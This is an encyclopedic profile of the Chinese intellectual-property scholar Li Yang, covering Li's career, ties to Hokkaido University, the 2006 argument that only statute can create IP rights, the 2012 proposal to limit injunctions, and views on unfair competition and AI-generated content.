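# Li Yang (李扬), Chinese scholar of intellectual-property law: career, main works and views on AI-generated content

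## Who Li Yang is and the posts Li has held

Li Yang (李扬) is a Chinese scholar of intellectual-property law and a professor at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing. Li has written on copyright, patents and unfair competition, and much of this work concerns how far the law should let one person stop others from using a text, an invention or an idea. More recently Li has turned to AI-generated content, meaning text, images, music or video that a model produces from a user's instructions. Li and Xing (2024) argued in *论人工智能生成内容在著作权法中的定性* (roughly, "How copyright law should classify AI-generated content") that copyright can protect such content.

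It matters whether they are right because if a picture from an image generator counts as a work under copyright law, somebody owns it and can sue people who copy it. If it does not, anyone may reuse the picture unless some other law forbids it. Li (2006), in *知的財産権の観念について* ("On the concept of intellectual property rights"), had argued that these rights exist only where legislation creates them, and that judges should read the legislation narrowly. Given that argument, one might have expected Li to leave machine output free for everyone.

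### Career

By 2004 Li was publishing on the theory of intellectual property. That year the Beijing publisher 法律出版社 (Law Press) issued a book on the foundations of the field that Li had co-written, and the journal 现代法学 (Modern Law Science) published Li's reply to an article by the law professor Yi Jiming. They disagreed about John Locke's labour theory of property, which holds that people own what they mix their labour with. Li had also represented the appellants in a lawsuit against the Japanese company Sokkia. The 2006 article lists no university beside Li's name, so it does not show where Li was teaching at the time.

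Li's first post with a firm date is at Shenzhen University, in southern China. In April 2012 the law school's website announced an article by Li and listed the school as Li's affiliation (Shenzhen University Law School, *李扬论文在《法律科学》发表*, 2012). That December, the author note to *知识产权人停止侵害请求权的限制* (Li and Xu, 2012), an article on limiting injunctions (court orders to stop infringing a right), described Li as a doctor of laws and a professor at the same school. The university and year of the doctorate are uncertain, as are the years Li arrived at Shenzhen and left.

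Li has also been a professor at Sun Yat-sen University's law school in Guangzhou. No reliable start or end date is available for that appointment, so placing it in the long gap between the Shenzhen and CUPL records would be guesswork.

Li was at CUPL's School of Civil, Commercial and Economic Law by September 2023, according to a Japanese law journal's list of its editors, 知的財産法政策学研究's *執筆者紹介* (2023). Li may have been appointed earlier, since the list shows only that Li held the post by then. The 2024 article on AI gives the same affiliation for both Li and Xing Hetong (邢贺通), and an updated editors' list, 知的財産法政策学研究's *執筆者紹介* (2026), still listed Li there in June 2026. An undated staff page, CUPL's *Institute Leadership*, lists Li as one of six professors in the university's Intellectual Property Law Institute.

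The same page lists offices in learned societies for two of Li's colleagues. Feng Xiaoqing is a vice chairman of the China Intellectual Property Law Society, and Liu Ying is a vice chair of the China Law Association on Science and Technology. The page lists no such office for Li, but this is weak evidence that Li has held none, because a staff page may be incomplete. It also remains uncertain whether Li has advised a court.

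### The connection with Japan

Li's ties with Japan are better documented than most of Li's career in China. They centre on Hokkaido University in Sapporo and the journal 知的財産法政策学研究 (roughly "Studies in intellectual property law and policy"), which a research centre at the university publishes. In August 2006, as part of a feature on theoretical trends in Chinese intellectual-property scholarship, the journal published a 55-page Japanese translation by 金勲 of Li's article on the concept of intellectual property rights. In a closing note Li thanked two Hokkaido professors, Yoshiyuki Tamura and Ko Hasegawa, and the university's Centre of Excellence researchers for their guidance. The note is good evidence that Li discussed the article with them, but it does not establish that Li ever enrolled at Hokkaido or held a visiting post there. Whether Li studied in Japan at all is an open question.

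Tamura is the most important of these contacts for Li's ideas. The last endnote of the 2006 article cites Tamura's 2003 book on markets, freedom and intellectual property for an account of what the market can do to protect intellectual creations and what the law has to do. In *知的財産法政策学の試み* ("An attempt at a policy study of intellectual property law"), Tamura (2008) raised an objection to Locke similar to Li's. Locke assumed that God gave people nature in common so that they would use it. Someone who has separated a thing from nature by labour may therefore claim it without asking everybody else, in order to use it before it rots. Tamura argued that this reasoning works for apples but does not seem to work for ideas, because an invention does not spoil and its inventor can go on using it while others do.

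Li clearly read Tamura, but the criticism of Locke in the 2006 article draws far more on Western writers, mainly the legal scholar Peter Drahos's *A Philosophy of Intellectual Property* (1996), but also the philosophers Kant, Rousseau and Robert Nozick. The endnotes support only a shared outlook with Tamura and some borrowing on the role of the market.

The exchange has also gone the other way. The article that Shenzhen's law school announced in 2012 explained to Chinese readers a Japanese rule that lets a defendant in a patent infringement case argue that the patent is invalid, and discussed what China could learn from it. Li's co-author on injunctions that year, Xu Qing (许清), was a doctoral researcher at Hokkaido.

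Li has sat on the journal's editorial committee since at least September 2023. Tamura, who by then had moved to the University of Tokyo, leads the committee with Ichiro Nakayama of Hokkaido. In both 2023 and 2026, the only members based outside Japan were Li, at a Chinese university, and Nari Lee, who teaches in Finland. The June 2026 issue includes an acknowledgement of a Japanese government research grant for a project on AI and intellectual property "in an age without scarcity of goods".

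### Patents, copyright and unfair competition

Li's arguments depend on differences between branches of law that people outside the field often confuse. Unlike a bicycle, which only its rider can use, a melody or a chemical process has no physical boundaries, and any number of people can use it at the same time once it is public. In the 2006 article, Li concluded from this that legislation has to set the boundaries. Each branch of law does so in its own way.

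Patent law covers inventions that are new, inventive and useful. The inventor applies to an office, which examines the application and publishes the result so that the public can see who owns what. Under the Chinese Patent Law in force when Li was writing, nobody else could make, use, offer for sale, sell or import a patented product for business purposes without the owner's permission. A patent binds even a second inventor who reached the same result independently. Li thought this unjust to the latecomer, though perhaps unavoidable, and pointed to rules that soften it, such as compulsory licences and protection for people who were already using the invention.

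Copyright requires no application or examination. In Li's account, the author's name on a work links the author to it. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying idea, so another novelist may take up the same theme in different words. The law also permits some uses without the owner's consent, including private study and small-scale copying for teaching.

Unfair competition law forbids certain business conduct without giving anyone a property right. A claimant who wins has a remedy against the defendant for that conduct, but owns nothing that would bind anyone else. Li stressed this point. On this view, the claimant has an interest or an advantage, such as the lead that comes from being first to market. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law also contains a general clause, which courts apply to conduct the specific provisions do not name, so the statute can cover a wide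 range of conduct.

Suppose a firm spends a year compiling a list of prices and a rival copies it overnight. Patent law doesn't protect the list because it is not a technical invention. Copyright helps only if the firm chose or arranged the entries in an original way. Unfair competition law might still cover the rival's copying, but the firm would have no claim against a student who copied the same prices for an essay.

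### Works and originality

Copyright protects works (作品), which Chinese law defines as original intellectual achievements in literature, art or science that can be expressed in some form. The governing statute is the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国著作权法* (2020), the third revision of the 1990 Copyright Law, and it applies to works whether published or not. There is little dispute that an AI-generated picture belongs to the field of art and has a form. According to Li and Xing, the dispute is over whether the picture is a human intellectual achievement and whether it can be original.

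Originality (独创性) means that a work comes from its author and shows some creative choice. Legal systems have differed on how much choice to require, and Li's notes to a 2006 article describe how the standard changed. English courts long required very little. A compilation qualified if its maker had spent some skill, knowledge or judgement on it and had not copied it from someone else, so telephone directories, tables of share prices and horse-racing schedules all had copyright.

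The United States Supreme Court rejected that approach in 1991, in *Feist v. Rural*. Rural, a telephone company, had compiled a directory of its area. Feist, a publisher, copied about 1,300 entries into its own directory, including four false ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. Rural lost even though Feist had clearly copied its work and Rural had clearly put labour into it. The Court reasoned that facts have no author. Someone who compiles facts can earn copyright through the way they select and arrange them, but listing names in the customary order involves no creativity. A European Union directive of 1996 adopted a similar test for databases, and Britain had to raise its standard.

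Li welcomed the change and wanted a demanding version of it. In the 2006 article, Li called for a certain "height of creation", meaning that a work should be a product of the human mind and bear its author's personality in both content and form. Telephone directories would not meet this standard. Li borrowed an example to show how personal such creation is: if one farmer grows no potatoes, another may grow them instead, but Shakespeare could not have written *Paradise Lost*, nor Milton *A Midsummer Night's Dream*.

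However the test is worded, judges have some latitude in applying it to particular cases. The Beijing High People's Court (2018) issued a guide for copyright trials that covers first what copyright protects, and then who owns it, whether the defendant infringed and what defences are available. Where judges have discretion, the court instructs them to strengthen copyright protection while also encouraging creation, helping works to circulate and balancing the interests of all sides. Li had leaned the other way in 2006, writing that when a provision on the reach of an intellectual property right allows several readings, the court should choose the one that favours the public.

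## The 2006 argument that only statute can create intellectual property rights

Li wrote the 2006 article to answer Yi Jiming, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had based a general theory of intellectual property on a lawsuit about which Li had inside knowledge. The latest website access date in Li's notes is 24 September 2005, so Li finished the Chinese text between then and the Japanese translation of August 2006.

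### The Sokkia lawsuit

Yi (2005) described the facts at length in *知识产权的观念* ("The concept of intellectual property"). In January 2000 three engineers in Hubei province, Ye Xiaoming, Liu Guojian and Ling Mo, tested a series of Sokkia total stations, which are surveying instruments that measure angles and distances. In some positions close to the horizontal, the instruments misread horizontal angles by up to 20 seconds of arc, although their stated accuracy was 2 seconds.

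Ye and Liu faxed Sokkia's Shanghai office, asking the company to stop sales and pay a reasonable consulting fee. Six people from the office came to see them that afternoon. Without a signed contract, Ye and Liu demonstrated their method, explained the fault and proposed a correction. In February they reported the fault to the national quality regulator, which confirmed it and suspended Sokkia's permission to import the series. Sokkia replaced the faulty chips free of charge and got its permission back. Its president wrote to Ye and Liu that the company would not have noticed the problem without them, but Sokkia paid them nothing.

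The engineers sued in September 2001 for 10 million yuan, claiming that Sokkia had infringed their "right in technical achievements", a phrase that no intellectual-property statute defined. The Wuhan Intermediate People's Court dismissed the claim. It held that the information was not a trade secret, partly because the engineers had volunteered it without asking for confidentiality. The Hubei High People's Court reversed the decision on appeal. It found that the two sides had formed a technical consulting contract, although they had never agreed a fee, and ordered Sokkia to pay 500,000 yuan.

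Li represented the engineers throughout the appeal and thought the case was an ordinary dispute about what Sokkia owed under a technology contract. Li's and Yi's summaries of the ruling differ on when the information stopped being secret. Li says the parties gave the secret away during their talks, but Yi says the High Court accepted that the information was still secret then and held that it stopped being secret later, when Sokkia told its customers without objection from the engineers and the engineers published it themselves. Yi's account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and a former judge of the High Court had given Yi case materials.

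The engineers won on contract either way, which supports Li's reading of the outcome. But they had also told the appeal court that their solution was intellectual property, without saying which kind, and Li rejects such claims in the article. An advocate's pleading need not match a scholar's opinion, but the conflict helps explain why Yi thought the case raised a wider question.

### The case for rewarding labour

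Yi used apples to explain the question. Someone who picks a wild apple owns it, and so does a farmer who plants a tree and harvests the fruit. A grower who breeds a better variety owns the new apples too, but that ownership doesn't cover the improvement, which other growers can copy. The improvement may be the most valuable thing the grower has made and the hardest to protect.

Statutes protect some improvements of this kind, but legislators can't keep up with technology. Yi therefore expected useful intellectual work to keep falling outside the existing categories. When it does, Yi argued, judges should start from the belief that labour, including mental labour, deserves respect, and look for a remedy in the rest of civil law. For Sokkia, Yi listed four possibilities: liability for misusing a trade secret, liability for bad faith in negotiations, a contract claim, and unjust enrichment (a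 duty to return a gain that has no legal basis).

Yi did not think a claim based on labour should always succeed. If the engineers owned their discovery outright, it would be unclear whether Sokkia had to pay them for every chip it replaced, or whether customers could repair their own instruments. Yi also pointed to Locke's condition that whoever takes something from the common stock must leave enough, and as good, for others. Limits on rights could therefore come from the labour theory itself.

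According to Li, the civil-law scholar Liang Huixing had reached a similar position in 1995. A Guangxi broadcasting newspaper had sued a coal miners' newspaper for reprinting its television listings. The first court held that the listings lacked originality and dismissed the claim. The appeal court agreed that they were not a work, but found for the broadcasting newspaper because it had put labour into them. Liang defended protection by asking whose interests weighed more. The law excluded news from copyright, and one could read the listings as news or as something else. Liang preferred the reading that let those who had created a benefit enjoy it. On this view, a judge may not turn a claimant away because the statute is silent, and should act as the legislature's capable assistant.

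This position is attractive. The miners' newspaper had saved itself trouble at a competitor's expense, and Sokkia had kept its Chinese market with the help of advice it didn't pay for. A judge who tells the claimants in such cases to wait for a new statute leaves them without a remedy.

Li took Yi to be asking judges to create new intellectual property rights on the basis of labour. That goes somewhat beyond what Yi proposed, since all four of Yi's routes for Sokkia rely on existing law, and Li accepted some of them later in the same article. Yi did think, however, that the engineers had a natural right before they reached court and that the judge's task was to find a way to honour it, whereas Li thought they had no such right unless a statute gave it to them.

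### The statutory principle

Li credited this idea to Zheng Shengli, who had set it out in a conference paper in October 2003. Under Zheng's statutory principle (知识产权法定主义), legislation fixes the kinds of intellectual property, what each right contains, how people acquire it and how long it lasts. Nobody may create a further right without the legislature's authority. Zheng reasoned that these rights affect consumers and the general public as well as the two parties in court. If lawmakers have not decided how to treat unoriginal databases or traditional knowledge, it is better to leave them in the public domain for the time being than to grant a right by mistake.

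Li turned Zheng's idea into a rule for the whole field, binding judges as well as legislators. Under this rule, statutes may use general language and judges may interpret it, but judges may not add a right where a statute leaves a gap. Li distinguished the rule from the nineteenth-century European ambition to write codes so complete that judges would only have to apply them mechanically.

### Li's four grounds

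Li began with English history, in which patents started as privileges from the Crown or Parliament. In *Darcy v. Allen* (1602), the holder of a royal licence over playing cards sued a man who had sold cards without one. The defendant's lawyer attacked monopolies in general but accepted them for inventions, for a reasonable time, because inventions benefit the public. The court held the card monopoly unlawful, and a statute of 1623 banned monopolies except those on new inventions.

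Copyright took longer to settle. The Statute of Anne (1709) gave authors 14 years of protection, and another 14 if they were still alive when the first term ended. Booksellers then argued that a permanent right existed under the common law, the law that English judges develop through their decisions. They won in *Millar v. Taylor* (1769), a case about a poem whose statutory term had expired. Five years later, in *Donaldson v. Becket*, the House of Lords rejected permanent copyright by 22 votes to 11.

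Li concluded that copyright had changed from a natural right into a statutory one. But by Li's own figures, the judges who advised the Lords agreed by 10 to 1 that authors had a common-law right to print their work first, and by 7 to 4 that publication did not end the author's right. They split 6 to 5 on each of two versions of the question of whether the Statute of Anne had displaced such rights, with the majorities going opposite ways. The case is good evidence that legislation prevailed over a right that judges had recognised, so it does little to show that judges cannot recognise one.

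Other scholars have also read this history differently. In *知识产权的私权与人权属性* ("Intellectual property as a private right and a human right"), Wu Handong (2003) described a change from feudal privilege to capitalist property, and stressed that the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property calls these rights private. Li didn't deny that they were private rights, but continued to think of them as privileges. Li and Xu still used that word in their 2012 article on injunctions.

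Li's second ground was that the labour theory cannot support Yi and Liang's position. Following Kant and Rousseau, Li argued that taking possession of something is only a fact, which becomes a right when the community accepts a duty to keep off it. Li also argued that labour leaves it unclear how far the right extends, and used two puzzles from Robert Nozick to show this. The first asks whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars owns the plot or the whole planet. The second asks whether someone who pours their own tomato sauce into the sea gains the sea or loses the sauce.

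An idea has no boundaries, and many people have usually helped to make it, since every inventor relies on earlier ones. As Peter Drahos had pointed out, if labour alone created ownership, all these inventors would have a share and the invention would become collective property. An invention's price doesn't show how much labour went into it either, because the price depends on competing products and on how much protection the law gives. Li also used the American scholar Wendy Gordon's reading of Locke. She argued that Locke's condition about leaving enough for others puts the public's claim before the creator's when the two conflict.

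These objections defeat the view that labour is enough for ownership, but Yi did not quite hold that view and relied on the same condition in Locke as Gordon did. Li accepted labour as an abstract basis for intellectual property and rejected it only as the direct test of who owns what. Li and Yi both wanted rewards with limits, but they disagreed over whether a judge could grant a reward when the legislature had not.

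The third ground, which was economic, starts from the point that any number of people can use a published idea at once. Li added that repeating the work of creation is wasteful. Inventing the same machine twice adds nothing, unlike a second harvest, which adds to the food supply. Li therefore argued that the law has to specify who the owner is, what they own and what other people may not do with it.

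Francis Gurry (2013), then head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, described the same economics in a speech, *知识产权的作用再思考* ("Rethinking the role of intellectual property"). He told of Columba, a sixth-century Irish monk accused of theft for copying a borrowed manuscript. Columba replied that he had stolen nothing because the lender still had the book, undamaged. The king ruled against him. Gurry then explained exclusive rights as a way of paying for knowledge that people could otherwise use for free.

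Li also recognised that people produce too little knowledge without legal exclusivity, and use too little of what exists with it. This is a good argument for setting boundaries on exclusive rights, but it doesn't show that only a legislature can set them. Li needed a further reason to distrust judges, because a court could also announce a boundary and apply it consistently, as the United States Supreme Court did for compilations in *Feist*.

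Some of that reason comes from the fourth ground, justice. Li combined the views of two American philosophers who disagreed about redistribution. Nozick held that people may keep whatever they acquired and exchanged fairly, however unequal the result, and that past injustice should be corrected. John Rawls held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst off. This raises the question of whether owners of intellectual property acquired it fairly.

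Li wrote that if there is one unjust institution that all of humanity must tolerate, it is intellectual property. Li argued that an author gets rights over a whole work even though nobody can separate what the author added from what the author took from the common culture. Li also considered patents unfair to people who later arrive at the same invention independently, and objected that in China the state paid for much research while well-connected scholars kept the proceeds. Because tracing and correcting all this would be impossible, Li drew on Rawls and proposed redistributing the benefits by keeping the rights narrow.

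Li therefore wanted legislators to begin with the harm a new right would do, including to other people's freedom to create, and to ask whether the market or another law already gave enough protection. In Li's view, most lawmakers instead assumed that intellectual property was just and then limited its excesses.

Parts of the argument are weak. Rawls was especially concerned with the worst off, but Li applied Rawls's principle to the whole public, including rich companies that would like to copy a rival's product for free. Li admitted in a note that the point about research funding was specific to China. The point seems to me a better argument for changing who owns publicly funded research than for narrowing every author's copyright.

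### What judges may do

Under this argument, judges should start with a strong presumption against the claimant. Li asked them to treat a gap in an intellectual-property statute as the legislature's deliberate choice to leave that benefit to the public. The same presumption leads Li to prefer narrow readings of owners' rights.

For example, the Copyright Law of the time allowed people to draw, photograph or film artworks on display in outdoor public places. Li said this included a sculpture that stood outside for an hour during an event, because the provision set no minimum period. Another example was the Patent Law, which gave owners control over imports but also let others use or resell a patented product once the owner had sold it. Li would let the second rule prevail, so that a trader could buy genuine goods abroad and import them without the owner's permission.

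Li defended this approach by drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared judges to novelists writing successive chapters of one book. Each must continue the story in a way that makes sense of what came before. Li preferred this to the view of the American judge Richard Posner, who wanted judges to choose the interpretation with the best consequences. Li feared that Posner's method would encourage judges to abuse and sell their power in a country where nobody effectively supervised them.

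That fear explains Li's distrust of judges better than the economics does. Li's reliance on Dworkin is awkward, though, because Li told judges in advance which side to favour. Dworkin's judge looks for the reading that best fits the law as a whole, and sometimes that reading will favour the owner. Li also conceded that Chinese statutes were vague and contradictory, which makes Dworkin's method hard to follow and leaves more to the judge's own preferences.

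### Is the principle too rigid?

Property law has a similar principle, under which people cannot invent new kinds of rights in land or goods. Liang Shangshang (2003), in *物权法定主义* ("The statutory principle in property law"), argued that the traditional version had made the law rigid and out of step with the economy. Liang proposed keeping the fixed list for basic rights such as ownership, but letting people freely create new rights to secure debts. Li did not propose such a division for intellectual property. Li accepted that legislators cannot foresee every technology, but thought the worry unnecessary because new claims could gain legal recognition in three other ways.

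One was general wording. If a statute lists some protected things and then adds a broad category, a judge can recognise a new right by interpreting that category. Li thought this was consistent with the statutory principle because the statute already contained the right. But it may give judges too much freedom. One of Li's examples was the World Intellectual Property Organization's founding convention, which covers all rights resulting from intellectual activity in industry, science, literature and art. A judge could interpret a clause that broad to protect almost anything. Li's rule of narrow reading would prevent this, but general wording would then be of little help to new claims.

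The second way was prompt amendment, but copyright law has changed slowly, with only three revisions between 1990 and 2020. Ding Wenjie's *论著作权法的范式转换* ("On the paradigm shift in copyright law", 2022) still listed unresolved disputes over live sports broadcasts, video-game images, musical fountains, short videos and AI-generated content, which Li later wrote about. The list carries more weight because Ding shares Li's view that copyright is fundamentally a restriction on other people's conduct. Li could reply that the purpose of the principle is to leave such things free while the legislature deliberates. But that reply defends delay, and Li had promised that amendment would deal with rigidity fairly thoroughly.

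The third way was through other laws: contract, unjust enrichment or unfair competition. This worked in Sokkia, where the engineers got 500,000 yuan without any new right and the judgment put no duty on other instrument makers. But a contract binds only its parties, and the two Guangxi newspapers had no contract with each other. Jiang Ge (2019), in *知识产权法与反不正当竞争法一般条款的关系* ("Intellectual property law and the general clause of unfair competition law"), cited the newspapers' dispute as an early example of courts protecting a new kind of product through the civil-law principle of good faith.

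By the time Jiang wrote, some courts had declined to apply intellectual-property law to sports broadcasts, game rules and fan fiction, and courts were often turning to the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law instead. Jiang thought the clause a poor substitute because it gives judges much less guidance than copyright and patent law, which contain worked-out answers to recurring problems. Relying on the general clause can therefore bring back the discretion that Li wanted to remove.

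Li answered by distinguishing between restraining conduct and creating property. A related question has since come up about Article 123 of China's Civil Code, which calls intellectual property rights "exclusive". Critics objected that this word leaves out protection through unfair competition law. He Songwei, in *論《民法典》中知識產權專有的體系功能* ("On the function of exclusivity in the Civil Code's intellectual-property clause"), replied that protection through exclusive rights and protection through unfair competition law both belong under Article 120, which deals with liability for wrongs. In He's account, the word "exclusive" in Article 123 distinguishes intellectual property from property rights in things. Li's distinction may matter little to a rival business, which has to stop copying in either case.

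Li still wanted to keep intellectual property connected to civil law. Another of Li's 2006 articles, cited in Wang Xiaojun and Liu Tieguang's *论专利无效宣告的追溯力* ("On the retroactive effect of patent invalidation"), proposed in its title to rebuild the field with civil law at its core. Yet near the end of the article on the statutory principle, Li wrote that judges must not apply general civil law where intellectual-property law forbids protection or does not positively grant it. Taken literally, that would rule out the third way almost completely, because claimants turn to general civil law when intellectual-property law has granted them nothing. Li may have meant only cases where the legislature had chosen to leave something free. But Li had also told judges to treat every gap as such a choice, and the article does not explain how they could tell deliberate gaps from other gaps.

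## Limits on injunctions, and the work on copyright and unfair competition

In 2006 Li asked judges not to add to the rights that intellectual-property owners already have. In December 2012, Li and Xu argued in the law journal 法学家 that courts should sometimes limit those rights by refusing to order an infringer to stop and making the infringer pay instead.

Chinese courts did not usually work this way. 张 and 姜 (2023), writing for the law firm Han Kun, trace the usual practice in patent cases to the civil law on physical property. Once a court had found infringement, it generally ordered the defendant to stop without considering anything else. This makes sense for physical property such as a garage, where the owner can have a stranger's car removed even if the stranger needed the space more.

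### Why an automatic order can do harm

Li and Xu start from Li's earlier view of intellectual property as a privilege and conclude that the public interest should limit how owners use it. They also argue that relying wholly on property rules is inefficient for intellectual property because its boundaries are vague. Under a property rule, nobody may use a thing without the owner's consent, so the owner can name any price, whereas a liability rule lets other people use it if they pay a price that a court sets.

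This is because the boundaries of a patent are harder to check in advance than those of land. A builder can survey a plot before pouring concrete, and can buy the strip next door or keep off it. A company designing a machine may not know which patents cover the design, or how broadly a court will interpret them, until the factory is running. By then the patent owner can demand a payment based on the cost of closing the factory, which may be far more than the invention is worth.

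They add that intellectual-property law is part of the wider system of competition law, so the law should restrain owners who damage competition by using their power to exclude. In their view, the existing limits on exclusivity could not deal with what happens after an infringement, so injunctions themselves had to be limited.

The argument from vagueness holds up better than some of Li's earlier economic arguments. *专利诉讼中停止侵害请求权行使限制的司法适用* ("How courts apply limits on stop orders in patent litigation"), a 2021 article on the same problem, also gives unclear wording as a reason for restraint. But it rejects the argument that courts should hold back because many people can use knowledge at once, on the ground that this would equally justify abolishing intellectual property. Li had relied on that feature of knowledge in 2006. Vagueness is a narrower reason, and it applies most strongly where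 the infringer could not have known the boundary in advance.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has built 1,000 combine harvesters, which sell for 300,000 yuan each, and a latch under the driver's seat turns out to infringe a patent. A licence for the latch normally costs 50 yuan per machine, so licensing the whole batch at the start would have cost 50,000 yuan. Now that the cabs are finished, fitting a different latch would cost 2,000 yuan per machine, or 2 million yuan in all.

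If the court orders the company to stop, the patent owner can demand up to 2 million yuan, 40 times the normal fee, for permission to sell the harvesters. The extra has nothing to do with how good the latch is. If the two sides can't agree, the company spends 2 million yuan replacing latches that worked.

Li and Xu would let the court refuse the injunction and instead award a sum, which could be several times the normal licence fee. At three times the fee, the company would pay 150,000 yuan. The owner would get 100,000 yuan more than from a licence, and the company would avoid a much larger bill for refitting the cabs.

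If courts charged only the normal fee, infringing would cost no more than asking permission, so companies would have little reason to ask. But at 40 times that fee, the company would be no better off than if it were ordered to stop.

### What courts should weigh

Li and Xu ask courts to balance the two sides' private interests against each other, and then private interests against the public interest. The factors they list are the relationship between the parties, the market, the particular circumstances of the claimant and defendant, and the public interest. They also want courts to vary the test's strictness by industry, because industries differ in how much they depend on the ability to exclude others.

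The harvester example suggests how these broad headings might work. Suppose the patent owner also makes harvesters, and some farmers prefer them because of the latch. If the owner loses 20 sales to the infringement, at a profit of 30,000 yuan each, the loss is 600,000 yuan, and an award of 150,000 yuan covers only a quarter of that. An order to stop then looks much more reasonable than it would if the owner made no products and only collected fees. It might also matter whether the company knew about the patent, whether it could easily buy another latch, and whether farmers would lose a harvest without the machines.

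The list resembles the test that the United States Supreme Court adopted in *eBay v. MercExchange* in 2006. According to 张 and 姜, a patent owner must show that the harm is irreparable, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that an injunction is reasonable given the hardship on each side, and that it would not harm the public interest. American courts granted far fewer injunctions afterwards, especially to owners who did not compete with the infringer. The American test requires the owner to justify the injunction, whereas Li and Xu describe their proposal as a restriction on a claim the owner already has. Their version may therefore be milder in practice, depending on who has to prove what.

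Their proposal also had partial precedents in China. In *论知识产权懈怠抗辩引入的必要性与规则构建* ("On introducing a defence of delay in intellectual property"), Dai Zhe quotes a 2009 Supreme People's Court opinion on owners who knowingly leave an infringement alone for a long time. If stopping the infringement would then create a serious imbalance between the parties, courts could cautiously consider withholding an injunction while still awarding reasonable compensation. In *论专利侵权诉讼中的停止侵权民事责任及其完善* ("On the duty to stop infringing in patent litigation"), Zhang Ling (2011) had also noted that leading cases no longer treated injunctions as automatic. Li and Xu contributed a general justification, covering all of intellectual property, for what courts were already doing in particular cases.

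### Later law and the problem of discretion

In 2016 the Supreme People's Court allowed a limited exception to injunctions in patent cases. Article 26 of its second interpretation on patent disputes lets a court refuse an injunction on public-interest grounds and require a reasonable fee instead. *专利停止侵害请求权限制的司法适用* ("Judicial application of limits on patent stop orders"), an article on that provision, argues for confining the exception to matters such as public safety and public health. The harvester company would probably fail that test unless food supplies were at risk. It would have a better chance under Li and Xu's approach, which also considers the imbalance between the parties.

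A wider exception gives judges more discretion, but *专利停止侵权责任例外中的公共利益规则* ("The public-interest rule as an exception to stopping patent infringement"), a 2024 study, reports that under the narrow one courts have decided similar cases differently, harmed private interests in the public's name and explained their decisions poorly.

The 2012 test is surprising coming from Li, because it gives Chinese judges much of the freedom that Li had feared in 2006 they would abuse, including the choice of a multiple. It is also in tension with the statutory principle. If legislation alone determines what a right contains, a judge who withholds an injunction seems to be taking back part of what the legislature gave. Li could answer that an injunction is only a remedy and that the right survives as long as the infringer has to pay. Both articles clearly favor the public over the owner, and Li seems to have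 distrusted judges mainly when they were enlarging rights.

Another objection to Li and Xu's multiple starts from their own premise that the boundaries are vague. Jiang Ge (2015), in *著作权法与专利法中"惩罚性赔偿"之非惩罚性* ("The non-punitive nature of 'punitive damages' in copyright and patent law"), concludes from this premise that courts should be careful with large awards. Later inventors often have to build on earlier ones, and if they risk paying several times over for crossing a boundary they could not see, some will stay well away from it and invent less. Jiang would allow increased damages mainly to make compensation complete, and would base the increase on how much the infringer had added, regardless of how much the infringer could afford.

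In *知识产权惩罚性赔偿的类型化适用与风险避免* ("Applying punitive damages in intellectual property by type and avoiding their risks"), Liu Yinliang (2022) takes a similar view of punitive damages, which Chinese statutes now allow at up to five times the ordinary award, and would reserve them for malicious infringement. Li and Xu's sum has a different purpose, because it replaces an injunction that might have cost the infringer much more. Even so, the harvester company would pay three times the fee without having done anything dishonest. A court could address this objection by keeping the multiple low for companies that could not have known they were infringing.

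### Patents that should not exist

An injunction does even more damage when the patent is invalid. Li addressed this problem in another 2012 article, written alone, which Shenzhen's law school lists as *日本专利权当然无效抗辩原则及其启示* ("Japan's defence that a patent is plainly invalid, and its lessons").

For most of the twentieth century, Japanese courts hearing infringement cases had to treat a registered patent as valid even if it had an obvious defect. The defendant had to ask the Patent Office to cancel it and wait until the cancellation was final. The old supreme court laid down this rule in cases from 1904 and 1917. 髙部 (2006), in *特許法104条の3を考える*, gives two reasons for it: a decision by a government body stands until a body with the authority to do so cancels it, and the Patent Office has technical knowledge that ordinary courts lack.

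Japan's Supreme Court changed its position on 11 April 2000 in a dispute between Texas Instruments and Fujitsu over the Kilby patent. According to the law firm City-Yuwa, the Supreme Court held that a court may dismiss a patent owner's claim as an abuse of right if the Patent Office would clearly invalidate the patent. The defendant no longer has to win at the Patent Office first. Many lower courts followed the ruling, and an amendment to the Patent Law took effect on 1 April 2005.

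The Japanese defence would probably help defendants in China. *知財訴訟に関する比較研究* ("Comparative research on intellectual-property litigation"), a study published by the Japan Patent Office, notes that in both countries an administrative body rules on validity before the courts do. A Chinese defendant with a good argument against a patent can therefore face a long wait while the infringement claim is pending. It is uncertain how much of the Japanese defence Li Yang wanted China to adopt. Another scholar, Li Xiaoming (2021), proposed a moderate version in *我国专利无效宣告制度的不足及其完善* ("Shortcomings of China's patent invalidation system"), which would keep the administrative procedure but let infringement courts examine validity to a limited extent. That would fit Li Yang's wish to stop owners from using rights beyond their proper scope.

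### Protecting what copyright leaves free

Li's books are harder to trace than the articles because many Chinese authors share the name 李扬. Apart from the 2004 Law Press volume, the 2006 article is the strongest evidence of Li's views on copyright and unfair competition, though Li may have revised them since.

Li accepted that claimants could still sue under unfair competition law, but he also held that judges should not use general civil law where intellectual-property law denies protection. If the same limit applies to the general clause of unfair competition law, a court could use the clause against deception or another independent wrong, but not against copying alone when copyright does not protect what was copied.

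One dispute concerned a campus novel that used the names of the martial-arts novelist Jin Yong's characters, along with simple traits and relationships. The trial court in Guangzhou found no copyright infringement, because the resemblance was too abstract, but held that the borrowing was unfair competition. Liu Jianchen (2024) criticises this result in *反不正当竞争法一般条款的保护限度* ("The limits of protection under the general clause"), arguing that copyright law leaves such elements free so that people can write new books with them, and that the court took that freedom away.

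Liu's account of how judges reach such results also weakens Li's distinction between restraining conduct and creating property. Courts often identify something the claimant spent money and effort on, ask whether the defendant used it without permission, and treat unauthorised use as unfair in itself. The defendant then has to justify the copying, much as a trespasser would have to justify entering land, whatever the law calls the claimant's interest.

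Yang Hongjun (2018), in *反不正当竞争法过度介入知识产品保护的问题及对策* ("The excessive use of unfair competition law to protect intellectual products"), proposes a rule close to Li's, that unfair competition law should not protect what the intellectual-property statutes deliberately exclude. Yang adds that over-protection reinforces itself, because businesses that become nervous about using free material avoid it or pay for it, which gradually strengthens the owners' rights.

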